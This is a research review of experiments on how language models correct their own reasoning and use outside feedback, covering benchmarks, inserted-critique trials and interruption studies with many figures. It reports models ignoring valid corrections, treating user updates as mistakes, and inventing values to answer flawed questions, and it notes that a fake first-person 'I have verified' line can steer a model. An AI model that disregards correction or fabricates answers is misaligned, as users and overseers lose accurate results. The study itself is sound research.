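Inserting "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word doesn't indicate where the error is, or even that there is one, so it works only by making the model check its reasoning. Some of the benefit of outside feedback may likewise come from the interruption rather than the comment. An experiment on inserted feedback would need a condition with only "Wait" to separate the two effects.

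However, the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon correct reasoning, because every item contains an error. In ordinary use much of the reasoning is sound, and Wang and colleagues found that heavy use of words that make a model doubt its work was associated with lower accuracy. "Wait" could therefore fix many planted errors and still do harm by disrupting correct reasoning elsewhere.

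It is also unclear which aspect of the label matters. An error in the user's message has a different author from one in the model's reply, but it also has a different position, since the model starts a new turn after reading it. *Self-Correction Bench* does not separate these two factors, but it does show that the model's activations differ between the two versions. Subtracting the average difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed its own error raised its accuracy on the arithmetic items from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to trigger correction in some other way.

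### Natural errors and fresh sessions

Planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones, because the model would not have made them itself. *Self-Correction Bench* includes a smaller test on errors that models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. When these errors reappeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case presenting the errors as someone else's would not help. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many natural errors a model could fix if it saw them as someone else's.

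The easiest way to present a model's own work to it as if it came from outside is to open a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In a new session, the reviewer saw only the finished piece, while in the original session it also had the full history of how the piece was made. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real errors with the share of real errors that the review found.

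| Review | F1 | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished piece only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session with the original instructions | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review in the same session. Song's first version had reported an advantage over all three alternatives. Song then rechecked the records and found that this advantage came from the first of three runs. Song also excluded one run of the single review because its records could not be verified. All three differences would have been significant with that run included.

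If the blind spot were as large as the one for planted arithmetic errors, the fresh session should have done clearly better than the same-session reviewer. That it did not may be partly because the same-session reviewer was explicitly asked to look for problems, which could have the same effect as "Wait". The low scores in every row may also obscure a difference, since a program matched reported problems to planted errors by line number and shared keywords, and could easily miss a correct finding that was worded differently. Even the one clear result is slightly confounded, because the second reviews and the fresh reviews differed in the language the model used.

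### Finding the error is not always enough

The view that models can repair errors but not find them goes back to Tyen and colleagues. In their tests, a model asked to judge each step separately found more errors, but it also objected to more traces that had none. An evaluator who comments at every pause may likewise raise more false alarms.

For the repair test, they gave PaLM 2 the true position of its first error. The program deleted that step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and then let it finish. As a comparison, the program did the same at a random step:

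| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0% | 10.6% |

Knowing an error's location added 7 to 24 points, depending on the task. But even with the exact location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, and on three tasks more than three quarters did. Finding errors was therefore not the only bottleneck for the models of 2023. The method also turned up to 11% of the right answers wrong, because a trace can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.

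An error's location can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Tyen and colleagues mixed true locations with random ones and estimated that, for most tasks, the gains would exceed the losses once a separate error-finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. A small model they trained to find errors beat a much larger model without that training on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was at most 38%.

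### Recovering from altered reasoning

A model may also recover without ever naming its error. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then slipped in a change, such as turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5", and the first model carried on as if it had written the altered text. In a second version of the test, the altered opening came from a different model. These are the results on GSM8K:

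| Model | Accuracy without changes | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

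Silver and colleagues stress that even models without reasoning training recovered to some extent. The two largest of these models did so in over 40% of cases, sometimes with phrases like "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". Despite this emphasis, the results are consistent with those of *Self-Correction Bench*. In both studies, models without reasoning training usually carried on from the error, and the reasoning models usually recovered.

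Although QwQ is a reasoning model, it recovered far less often when another model wrote the opening. DeepSeek-R1 did not have this problem. Based on QwQ's completions, Silver and colleagues suggest that it starts checking itself only when the text so far is in its own style. This could matter for mid-generation feedback, since a comment in an unfamiliar style might disrupt the self-checking it is meant to support.

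The changes were small and the original question was still available, so a model could recover just by rereading it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the task artificially easy. A mistaken plan for the whole solution would be a harder test, because there would be no single number to correct.

Most of this evidence comes from open models, many of them small, partly because planting an error requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which most commercial providers don't allow. Song's study used a leading commercial model, but only to review finished work. None of these studies covers the reasoning of the strongest models of late 2026.

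### How far training changes the picture

The large difference between DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary models in the table suggests that self-correction depends heavily on training. In 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. The model answers each question twice, and the reward favours second answers that improve on the first. Before this training, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, revision raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. SCoRe needs an answer key only during training. Training improved the accuracy of first answers by more than revision then added, so part of the benefit was that the model had become better at solving the problems.

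Later reasoning models learned to check themselves within a single trace, often through training that rewarded only the final answer. *Self-Correction Bench* identifies the training data of ordinary models as a likely cause of the blind spot. In five collections of training examples for models without reasoning training, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of traces from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People who write example answers tend to leave out their false starts, so models trained on those answers get few examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake.

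Training Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its average blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, which suggests that it learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new knowledge. On the arithmetic items, its accuracy after its own errors rose from about 2% to 36%, while its accuracy after the user's errors fell from 65% to 56%. Since the blind spot is a ratio of the two, a little of the reduction comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors.

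Models with full reasoning training had a small blind spot or none. Some of them did better than their ordinary counterparts largely because they started checking on their own. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer after 56.7% of the errors planted in its own output, and after 90.2% when the program added "Wait". DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, reached it after 90.8% without the added "Wait".

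Training can also teach a model to check less. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on correct solutions the model had written with VERS on, then tested it with VERS off. It used 33.2% fewer tokens on a mixed set of mathematics problems and lost 0.85 points of accuracy. On harder problems, it used 28.7% fewer and lost 1.44 points. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct solutions from ordinary runs barely shortened the reasoning.

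So training can make a model check its work and can reduce how much it checks, but teaching it which checks to make appears to be harder. The models in *FoE* all had reasoning training and checked their work freely, but their later solutions seldom repaired a wrong first one. The models that learned from VERS's traces still lost the most on the problems where checks matter most. An outside evaluator who can recognize when a check matters would add something that neither kind of training has yet provided.

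## Trials of paused reasoning with inserted feedback

Wang and colleagues published their trial of Think-with-Me in January 2026. The solver, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, worked on problems in mathematics, science and programming. In most runs, the evaluator was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The solver's scores rose on every test, in some cases by more than 30 percentage points. It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from outside feedback, because the trial did not include the comparison that would isolate the feedback's effect.

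### Scores with a model as evaluator

There were six tests: GSM8K, MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME (AIME24 and AIME25), GPQA, and LiveCodeBench, from which Wang and colleagues took 175 programming problems. In most runs the context window, which limits how much text the model can work with, was 8K (8,192) tokens. They repeated four of the tests at 32K:

| Test | Solver alone, 8K | Think-with-Me, 8K | Solver alone, 32K | Think-with-Me, 32K |
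|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.7% | 95.8% | 92.7% | not tested |
| MATH500 | 84.1% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 94.2% |
| AIME24 | 40.0% | 73.9% | 50.0% | 75.9% |
| AIME25 | 35.7% | 71.4% | 43.3% | not tested |
| GPQA | 22.3% | 65.2% | 16.7% or 27.5% | 37.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.3% | 34.9% | 22.0% or 32.0% | 37.3% |

Where a cell has two figures, the paper gives both in different places.

The comparison also covered larger reasoning models, a prompt to think briefly, training that rewarded only short correct answers, and six published methods for making reasoning more efficient. With the 8K window, Think-with-Me beat all of them on both AIME exams. On each of the other four tests, at least one alternative did slightly better. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the solver scored 37.7% after training on the length reward alone, with no pauses or comments.

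The evaluator solved only 16.7% of the AIME24 problems by itself. Even if it and the unaided solver had solved entirely different problems, together they would have solved 56.7%, well short of 73.9%. The evaluator therefore can't have raised the score just by supplying answers it could have worked out alone.

### The effect of the token window

An 8K window favours any method that shortens reasoning, because a model that reasons at length can fill the window before it reaches an answer. In *SOMA*, Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models of about the solver's size a limit of 32,768 tokens. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the models used 16,719 and 13,718 tokens on average, so an 8K window would have been too small for many of those problems.

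With the larger window, the gain from Think-with-Me on AIME24 shrinks from 34 points to 26, so window size can explain only part of the gain. On LiveCodeBench, the larger window raises the score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, from 32.6% to 54.9%, moving it from below Think-with-Me's 37.3% to far above it.

### Figures that disagree

According to the abstract, Think-with-Me reduced reasoning length on AIME24 by 81% compared with QwQ-32B with an 8K window. In the main table, the average falls from 4,053 tokens to 1,182.5, a 71% reduction. In three other tables, Think-with-Me's average is 1,998 tokens, which would make the reduction 51%. Two of the average lengths in the 8K results, 8,752 and 9,310 tokens, are longer than the window.

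Accuracy also varied. In a second experiment, with three runs of each AIME exam instead of 32, the same solver and evaluator scored 65.6% on AIME24 and 55.6% on AIME25. Results from fewer runs are more affected by chance, but the 16-point drop from the first experiment on AIME25 is over three times the standard error for 90 attempts.

In the main table, the AIME24 scores of the four unaided reasoning models all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30 (12, 16, 20 and 21). Averages over 32 runs would almost never all come out that way. Wang and colleagues seem to have run these models only once. If so, the solver's 40.0% could easily be off by several points.

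The GPQA results are the least reliable. The main table gives Think-with-Me 65.2%, but a comparison of pause points gives 29.9% for what seems to be the same set-up, with the same average length. The main table also gives the evaluator alone 10.6%, though guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options. The scoring program probably failed to recognize many answers. The window can't explain the low score, because the evaluator doesn't write long traces. Since the evaluator also checks the format of the answer, part of the gain may come from better formatting, as *The Calibration Floor* found for self-correction.

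All of this makes the exact size of the gain uncertain, though it doesn't show that the method fails. No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### What causes the gain

Think-with-Me combines training, pauses and comments. The AIME24 results give a rough idea of what training and comments do separately:

| | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained solver | 40.0% | 33.8% |
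| Trained solver | 45.7% | 73.9% |

Comments lowered the untrained solver's score on AIME24, and on MATH500 they lowered it from 84.1% to 75.2%. Another table lists its AIME24 score with comments as 36.7%, which is still below its score without them. Comments helped the untrained solver on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Training without comments added under six points on AIME24, and the large gain appeared only when the solver was trained and also received comments.

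The bottom row is an imperfect comparison because the solver without comments was trained only on the length reward, although that reward also favours correct answers. Wang and colleagues do not report how the fully trained solver performs with the evaluator switched off. If it still scored 65%, the training would explain most of the improvement.

They also removed or changed one part at a time:

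| Version | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.9% | 90.6% |
| Training by imitation instead of GRPO | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| No tags around the comments | 57.9% | 86.4% |
| Pauses at blank lines | 56.4% | 86.6% |
| Pauses after every sentence | 51.1% | 82.4% |
| Only two verdicts, complete or incomplete | 44.1% | 81.6% |
| Pauses every 256 tokens | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| Solver alone, untrained | 40.0% | 84.1% |

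Every change lowered the AIME24 score by at least ten points, and with pauses every 256 tokens the solver did worse than it had alone. The solver had trained with tagged comments, four verdicts and pauses at transition words. The paper describes no retraining for the versions that changed these, so some of the loss may come from using a format the solver had not trained on, and the table may overstate how much each part matters in itself.

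Halving the reward's weight on correctness, format or length lowered the AIME24 score to between 42% and 46%. Those scores are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests three runs, so the fairer comparison is with the full method's 65.6% over three runs. A drop of at least 20 points from a modest change in one weight also suggests that the best result is fragile. The paper reports training with only one random seed, and repeating it with others would show how much the result varies.

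The signal to stop probably explains part of the gain. In Vitenko's test, stopping a model once its answer had settled reduced its accuracy, but that model had another 12,288 tokens to use. With an 8K window, a model that doesn't stop in time may run out of tokens before it answers. DEER, which stops the reasoning early but adds no comments, scored 54.1% on AIME24. If DEER ran on the same solver, which the paper does not specify, early stopping alone could account for 14 of the 34 points.

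An outside model can also help by steering the reasoning without criticizing it. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model chose only the first token of each step, usually a word like "so" or "wait" that sets a direction but adds almost no content. A 7-billion-parameter model, the same one Think-with-Me starts from, wrote the rest. Average accuracy rose by 6.2%.

Still, the content of the comments seems to matter. The best evidence comes from changing the evaluator while keeping the solver, the pauses and the tags the same. On AIME24, the solver scored 63.3% with a 32-billion-parameter evaluator, 73.9% with the usual one and 76.6% with Kimi K2, a stronger model. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 29.1%, 34.9% and 40.6%. The stronger evaluators also agreed more closely with human judgements of the same reasoning. But even the weakest evaluator was over four times the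 size of the solver, so these results do not show what an evaluator of equal ability would add.

The version with two verdicts suggests the same conclusion, since its comments never explain what is wrong. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied the parts of a comment separately. They put a critique in a model's context and measured how the model's token probabilities changed around a known error. Quoting the faulty sentence mainly determined where the probabilities changed, while the explanation did more to reduce the model's probability of repeating the wrong text.

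### People as evaluators

Wang and colleagues also had five graduate students in computer science act as evaluators. To limit the work, they used 90 samples from each test, or three runs of each AIME exam:

| Test | Solver alone | Model as evaluator | Person as evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| MATH500 | 86.7% | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| AIME24 | 44.4% | 65.6% | 61.6% |
| AIME25 | 38.9% | 55.6% | 61.1% |
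| GPQA | 25.6% | 66.7% | 64.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 36.7% | 34.4% |

With 90 samples, the differences between people and the model are too small to rank them. The AIME24 figure for people, printed as 61.62%, also contains an error, because no number of correct answers out of 90 gives that percentage.

The students worked fast:

| | Model as evaluator | Person as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per problem | 0.8 to 5.1 | 0.9 to 6.3 |
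| Tokens of feedback per problem | 72 to 389 | 19 to 64 |
| Seconds spent on feedback per problem | 3 to 22 | 3 to 60 |

On AIME25, the students spent an average of 60 seconds per problem on feedback, and the finished traces averaged 2,384 tokens. The students must have skimmed, because even if they also read along during the 54 seconds the solver spent writing, they would have had to read about 21 tokens a second, several times normal reading speed.

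This makes it hard to attribute the GPQA gain to the feedback. The students spent about 18 seconds per question and wrote about 11 tokens per comment, yet the score rose by 39 points. People trained in computer science can hardly have supplied enough graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry in that time to explain the rise. Most of it must come from something else, such as the solver's training, the moments at which it stopped, or the scoring problem.

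### What the evaluator costs

The reported length includes the solver's reasoning and the comments, but not the evaluator's reading of the trace at every pause. If a program stores its earlier calculations, the evaluator processes each part of the trace only once, but a token takes about ten times as much computation in a model ten times the size. On that basis, solving an AIME24 problem with Think-with-Me takes roughly four to seven times as much computation as using the solver alone, depending on which of the two average lengths is right.

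The running times look better, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. Think-with-Me took 62 seconds per problem on AIME24, compared with 50 for the solver alone, and 36 seconds on GPQA, compared with 79. Running both models locally needed 188 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 41. Wang and colleagues point out that users could reach the evaluator through an outside service, but this would move the computation without reducing it.

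*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method in which a supervisor criticizes each step of a finished solution. It uses a fuller measure that includes the supervisor's tokens, and finds that the method uses 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as a vote among five solutions. A matching test for Think-with-Me would compare it with a vote among four to seven attempts by the solver, but the trial does not include this comparison.

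### The missing control

To isolate the benefit of an outside evaluator, the solver would have to comment on its own reasoning at the same pauses, with the same tags, verdicts and amount of training. Wang and colleagues report no such test. The nearest one uses Self-Refine, which gives feedback on finished answers, with the untrained solver:

| | MATH500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
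| Solver alone | 84.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Self-Refine, own feedback | 89.9% | 28.5% | 19.2% |
| Self-Refine, feedback from the 72B evaluator | 87.0% | 25.0% | 29.6% |
| Think-with-Me | 90.6% | 65.2% | 34.9% |

On MATH500 and GPQA, the solver's own feedback worked slightly better than feedback from the much larger model. The larger model's feedback was better only on programming. On MATH500, Self-Refine with the solver's own feedback came within a point of Think-with-Me, though it used more than twice as many tokens. Part of Self-Refine's gain may come from having more room to reason, since each new attempt lets it go beyond what one 8K window allows.

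Wang and colleagues take these results as evidence that feedback after the answer does not suit reasoning models. But the last two rows of the table differ in timing, training and the form of the comments, so any of the three could explain the gap between them. The trial also doesn't compare the solver's own feedback with outside feedback during the reasoning, which is when Think-with-Me uses outside feedback.

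Gao and colleagues did make that comparison with Once-More. Their small model improved far more when a larger model checked its work than when it checked its own. This is the best evidence that a stronger outside evaluator can help while a model is still writing, but it comes from one short exam and from models with their reasoning mode switched off.

Another useful control is to interrupt the model without telling it anything, and Maniparambil and colleagues came close to this. They had Olmo-3-32B-Think criticize 55 wrong traces it had written on 39 hard mathematics problems. They cut each trace at the first sentence the critique had flagged, inserted that part of the critique with the words "Wait, I should correct this reasoning", and let the model continue. In the control, they cut the trace at a fixed depth and inserted only the "Wait" sentence.

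| | All 39 problems | 19 problems the model had never solved in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" sentence only | 10.9% | 4.3% |
| "Wait" sentence and critique | 13.4% | 9.3% |

The difference over all 39 problems could be due to chance, but the difference on the unsolved problems is statistically significant. So the critique seems to add something beyond the interruption, at least on problems that the model otherwise can't solve. But the cuts were in different places, so some of the benefit may come from deleting the text after the error. The model also saw a reference solution when it wrote the critique, which makes this oracle feedback even though the model criticized its own work. *InT* (2026), in which a model proposes corrections to its own reasoning steps, also relies on a reference solution.

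Without such help, a small solver would probably evaluate its own reasoning poorly. Even with the reference solution, Qwen3-1.7B's critiques pointed to within five sentences of a real error in only about a fifth of its wrong traces. GPT-5.2's critiques did so in about 60% of the same traces. Think-with-Me would therefore probably do worse if the solver wrote its own comments, but nobody has measured by how much.

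### Other trials from 2026

Qian and colleagues tested a lighter kind of outside feedback, without training the solver. Their system, SOMA, pauses the solver about every 256 tokens, at a line break. A small, fast monitor then estimates the probability that a given description fits the reasoning so far. One description is that the solver has reached an answer and keeps rechecking it without naming a specific concern. If the probability of this is above 50%, SOMA inserts a reminder to consider whether the recent checks are useful. If the behaviour persists, SOMA ends the reasoning and has the solver answer.

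With Qwen3-8B, SOMA cut tokens by 36%, while average accuracy went from 91.0% to 91.3%. With the other solver, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it cut tokens by 16%, and accuracy went from 84.4% to 84.8%. These counts leave out the tokens the monitor reads, as Think-with-Me's counts do for its evaluator. On the AIME problems, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 36.7% to 45.0% for the Llama model, but these gains amount to only four and five problems out of 60, with one attempt at each. On another competition test, Qwen3-8B solved two fewer problems out of 40 with SOMA.

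SOMA's results suggest that pausing every 256 tokens is not harmful in itself. In the Think-with-Me trial, the evaluator commented at every such pause, up to a limit of 1,000 comments, whereas SOMA's monitor usually adds no comment. The solver in SOMA is also told in advance that reminders may appear, which may partly substitute for the training used in Think-with-Me.

The clearest benefit came on questions that have no answer because they lack information or contain contradictions. Solvers often identified the flaw in the question while reasoning, but then made up a value so they could answer anyway. With SOMA, the share of these questions that solvers declined to answer rose by 17 and 21 percentage points. The monitor needed no mathematical knowledge because the solver had already written down the flaw.

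*MentorCollab* (2026) also argues that short cues, given only when they help, work better than having a larger model take over part of the writing, which makes the smaller model's traces longer without reliably fixing its errors.

All of these trials used small or mid-sized open models as solvers, and none tested a leading model from late 2026. Such a model would make fewer mistakes on these problems, and catching the remaining ones would take a much stronger evaluator.

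In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let people edit a model's reasoning instead of commenting on it. They think a model would ideally pause at each step for confirmation, but judged that current models do not support this, so the person edits the reasoning after the model answers. A program then highlights the edit, trims the text before it, removes most of the text after it and hides the numbers in the text it keeps. The model solves the problem again from this edited version.

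On science and mathematics problems, this method raised the rate of successful corrections by over 25% compared with pointing out errors in conversation, and it used about 40% fewer tokens. The token count includes the text the model reads as well as what it writes, so carrying the full history in each conversation raised the total for that approach. Zhou and colleagues developed the method because, like Gao and colleagues, they had seen models acknowledge an error and then repeat it.

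## Experiments on whether models use the feedback they get

Outside feedback helps only if the model acts on it. This is called uptake, and it is harder to measure than accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tells a model that step 3 of the bakery problem is wrong. The model may ignore the comment, solve the whole problem again and still reach the correct answer, 19. Or it may use the comment to redo the division, get 14, and then answer wrongly because it forgets to add the 5 rolls. Comparing the same model's results with and without the comment gives a better measure, but it can't show whether the model reasoned about the comment or copied from it.

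In the Think-with-Me trial, comments lowered the untrained solver's scores on two mathematics tests. The result doesn't show whether the comments were poor or the solver handled them badly. Researchers need reliable feedback to measure how well models handle it.

### Ten tries with an informed evaluator

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the evaluator the correct answer. A solver answered a question, and a program compared its answer with the key. If the answer was wrong, the evaluator wrote feedback, and the solver tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context. This repeated until the solver answered correctly or had completed ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested both with and without extended thinking.

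They compared three grades of feedback:

- Binary feedback only tells the solver that its answer was wrong.
- In self-generated feedback, the solver itself sees the correct answer, plus a worked solution if there is one, and explains which step went wrong.
- In strong-model feedback, GPT-4.1 mini writes the explanation from the same information.

The instructions told the evaluator not to reveal the answer, and a program replaced any mention of it with the word "[masked]". Other steps of the solution could stay in. In the bakery problem, the evaluator could write that 126 ÷ 9 is 14 and that each café already has 5 rolls, which leaves only an addition. (In the tests on multiplying large numbers, the program hid the partial products as well, for this reason.)

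Llama 4 Maverick scored higher with feedback from a strong model than with binary feedback, rising from about 47% to 73.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 86% to 96.5% on GPQA. In both conditions, the solver was told its answer was wrong and had the same number of tries, so it must have used some of what the evaluator wrote. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the solver correcting its own reasoning and how much came from steps the evaluator supplied.

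### How far the models fell short

Scores rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with the accuracy of an ideal solver that makes full use of the feedback. The best models ended 15–25% below the ideal solver on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

The ceiling depends on why the solvers failed. To find out, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the full record of each question that Claude never got right. It sorted the failures into those where the solver did not apply clear and accurate feedback, those where the feedback itself was poor, and the rest. These are the results for Claude with extended thinking:

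| Test | Did not apply good feedback | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels in 96% of the cases they checked, but some of the percentages are based on very few questions. AIME has 30 problems, so a shortfall of 15–25% is about five to seven problems, and the GPQA figures are consistent with six failures out of seven.

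Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call failures of the first kind "feedback resistance". Although the term suggests stubbornness, it would presumably also cover a solver that accepts a hint but can't carry out the remaining steps. Such failures may partly explain the results of their hardest test, in which models had to multiply numbers using unfamiliar rules and none scored above 20% after ten rounds. The researchers acknowledge that the feedback was also weaker on this test.

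Difficulty is a poor explanation for the solvers' failures on GPQA. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would reach the right one after at most three wrong answers, without understanding the hints or the science. But the solvers kept returning to one or two options already marked wrong, which is the study's clearest evidence that models fail to use even simple feedback. Because elimination alone could produce a perfect score, a final score of 96.5% on GPQA is less impressive than it looks.

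The design can't show whether feedback does harm, because the program sends back only wrong answers, as in the early self-correction experiments that relied on an answer key. In ordinary use, an evaluator also comments on correct work and is sometimes mistaken, and a model that resists a mistaken comment is better off. The experiment doesn't measure this benefit of resistance, only the corrections a model misses by resisting valid feedback.

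### Why the solvers did not change their answers

The results did not support several plausible explanations for why solvers resist feedback. Solvers were barely more resistant on problems that take more steps. Llama 3.3's results on questions about people and things did not vary consistently with the subject's familiarity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of questions does not explain the resistance.

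When asked, the solvers replied over 95% of the time that they understood the feedback, and over 96% of the time that they would update their view, but they often failed to update it. A model's reply that it accepts feedback is therefore no evidence that it will use it.

Confidence did predict resistance. To measure it, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the solver and grouped those with the same final answer. They then computed the semantic entropy

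H = −sum of P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the estimated probability of each group C. If a solver answers 21 to the bakery problem in 48 of 50 samples and 19 in the other two, H is about 0.17 (using natural logarithms and treating the shares as probabilities). If it spreads its answers evenly over five numbers, H is 1.61. On questions with the lowest entropy, feedback fixed almost none of the wrong answers. On those with the highest, it fixed 40% to 80%.

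This result is partly mechanical, because a solver that varies its answers has more chances to hit the right one in ten tries, whether or not it understands the feedback. The samples also came from a solver that already had the feedback in its context, so low entropy around a wrong answer is partly another sign that the feedback had not changed the solver's answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues say they lack a definitive explanation of why models resist feedback.

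If solvers repeat themselves, a program can try to force variety. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round, which makes less likely tokens more common, barely helped the two Llama 4 models. Raising it worked better when the program also generated 25 answers at each retry, discarded any that repeated an earlier wrong answer, and picked one of the rest at random. Scores then rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the ceiling.

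On GPQA, after a solver has given three different wrong answers, only the right option can pass the filter. A solver that still fails must not have produced that option in any of its 25 samples, at least in a form the program could read. More sampling can't help much when the model gives the right answer almost no probability. The filter also can't discard wrong answers without an answer key, which limits its use outside experiments.

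### A newer comparison with and without feedback

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measures uptake more directly. A model improves a flawed reply either with or without a comment on what is wrong, and the evaluation asks whether the new reply resolves the issue in the comment. The test covers 2,000 replies with planted flaws and 1,000 more natural cases:

| | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
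|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted flaws | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, planted flaws | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, natural cases | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, natural cases | 26% | 53% |

The small model gained more percentage points, and the paper concludes that small models benefit more from feedback. But the small model had far more left to fix. In the natural cases, feedback closed 63% of the gap between the large model's unaided result and a perfect score, compared with 36% for the small model. With planted flaws, it closed 68% of the gap for the large model and 61% for the small one. By this measure, the large model made better use of the feedback, though it still left 11% of the natural issues unresolved. Every reply in the test had a flaw, so the test can't show whether feedback harms good replies.

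### Changing the problem during the reasoning

In those experiments, feedback arrived after a finished answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted new information while models were still reasoning. They first let a model M answer a question q without interruption, which gives a trace r of T tokens. They then cut that trace after a fraction X of its length, inserted a text i, and let the model continue to a new ending r′ and answer a′:

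M(q, r_{:X}, i) → (r′, a′)

Here r_{:X} is the part of the trace before the cut. The cuts fall at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the trace. The main measure is the accuracy A_i(X), the probability that a′ is correct for a given cut and inserted text. Another measure is the number of tokens written after the cut.

In one set of experiments, the inserted text changed the problem. For example, the bakery problem could start with 20 rolls per tray, and the inserted text would later change that to 24. The researchers used GPT-5 to alter existing problems and write the corrections that restore the originals, and they checked every pair. In one pair, the model first has to find the smallest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 units. The update changes the sides to 8 units and the goal to finding the largest perimeter.

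A model might have recognized the original problem from its training and recalled the answer. To rule this out, the researchers gave models the altered problems without any update. The models almost never produced the original answers.

Accuracy generally fell as the updates came later, by up to 60%. For updates inserted 30% of the way through the reasoning trace, Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors to what they call self-doubt, in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and continues with the original problem. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of the 50 cases they labelled by hand. In one trace, Qwen3-8B wrote that the user might have made a mistake, then answered 82 instead of the correct 371 because its earlier calculation seemed consistent. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and was rare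 in gpt-oss-20B.

The models had some reason not to accept the updates immediately. They had been instructed to expect updates between special tags, but each update contradicted the question and appeared in the middle of their own reasoning, and they could not determine by calculation which version was right.

### A short note that restores trust

Wu and colleagues then surrounded the update with a note in the model's own voice. The note states that the user has sent an update and includes the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." The model then starts to revise its reasoning. Adding the note fully repaired the losses on GSM8K and MATH500 and reduced them on AIME and programming problems, where Qwen3-8B remained especially fragile. A paraphrased note worked about as well.

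With the note, revising the reasoning usually took fewer total tokens than starting again would have. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20B never needed more than 110% of the tokens it used without an update, even when the update came late. Very small models did much worse. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy dropped by up to 75% even on the easier mathematics problems.

The note works because the model continues from a text in which it appears to have verified the update, although it hasn't verified anything. All the updates in the study were correct and useful, so the results don't show how the note would affect a false one, but it would probably make a false update more persuasive too. A system that uses such a note therefore has to check the source of the update itself.

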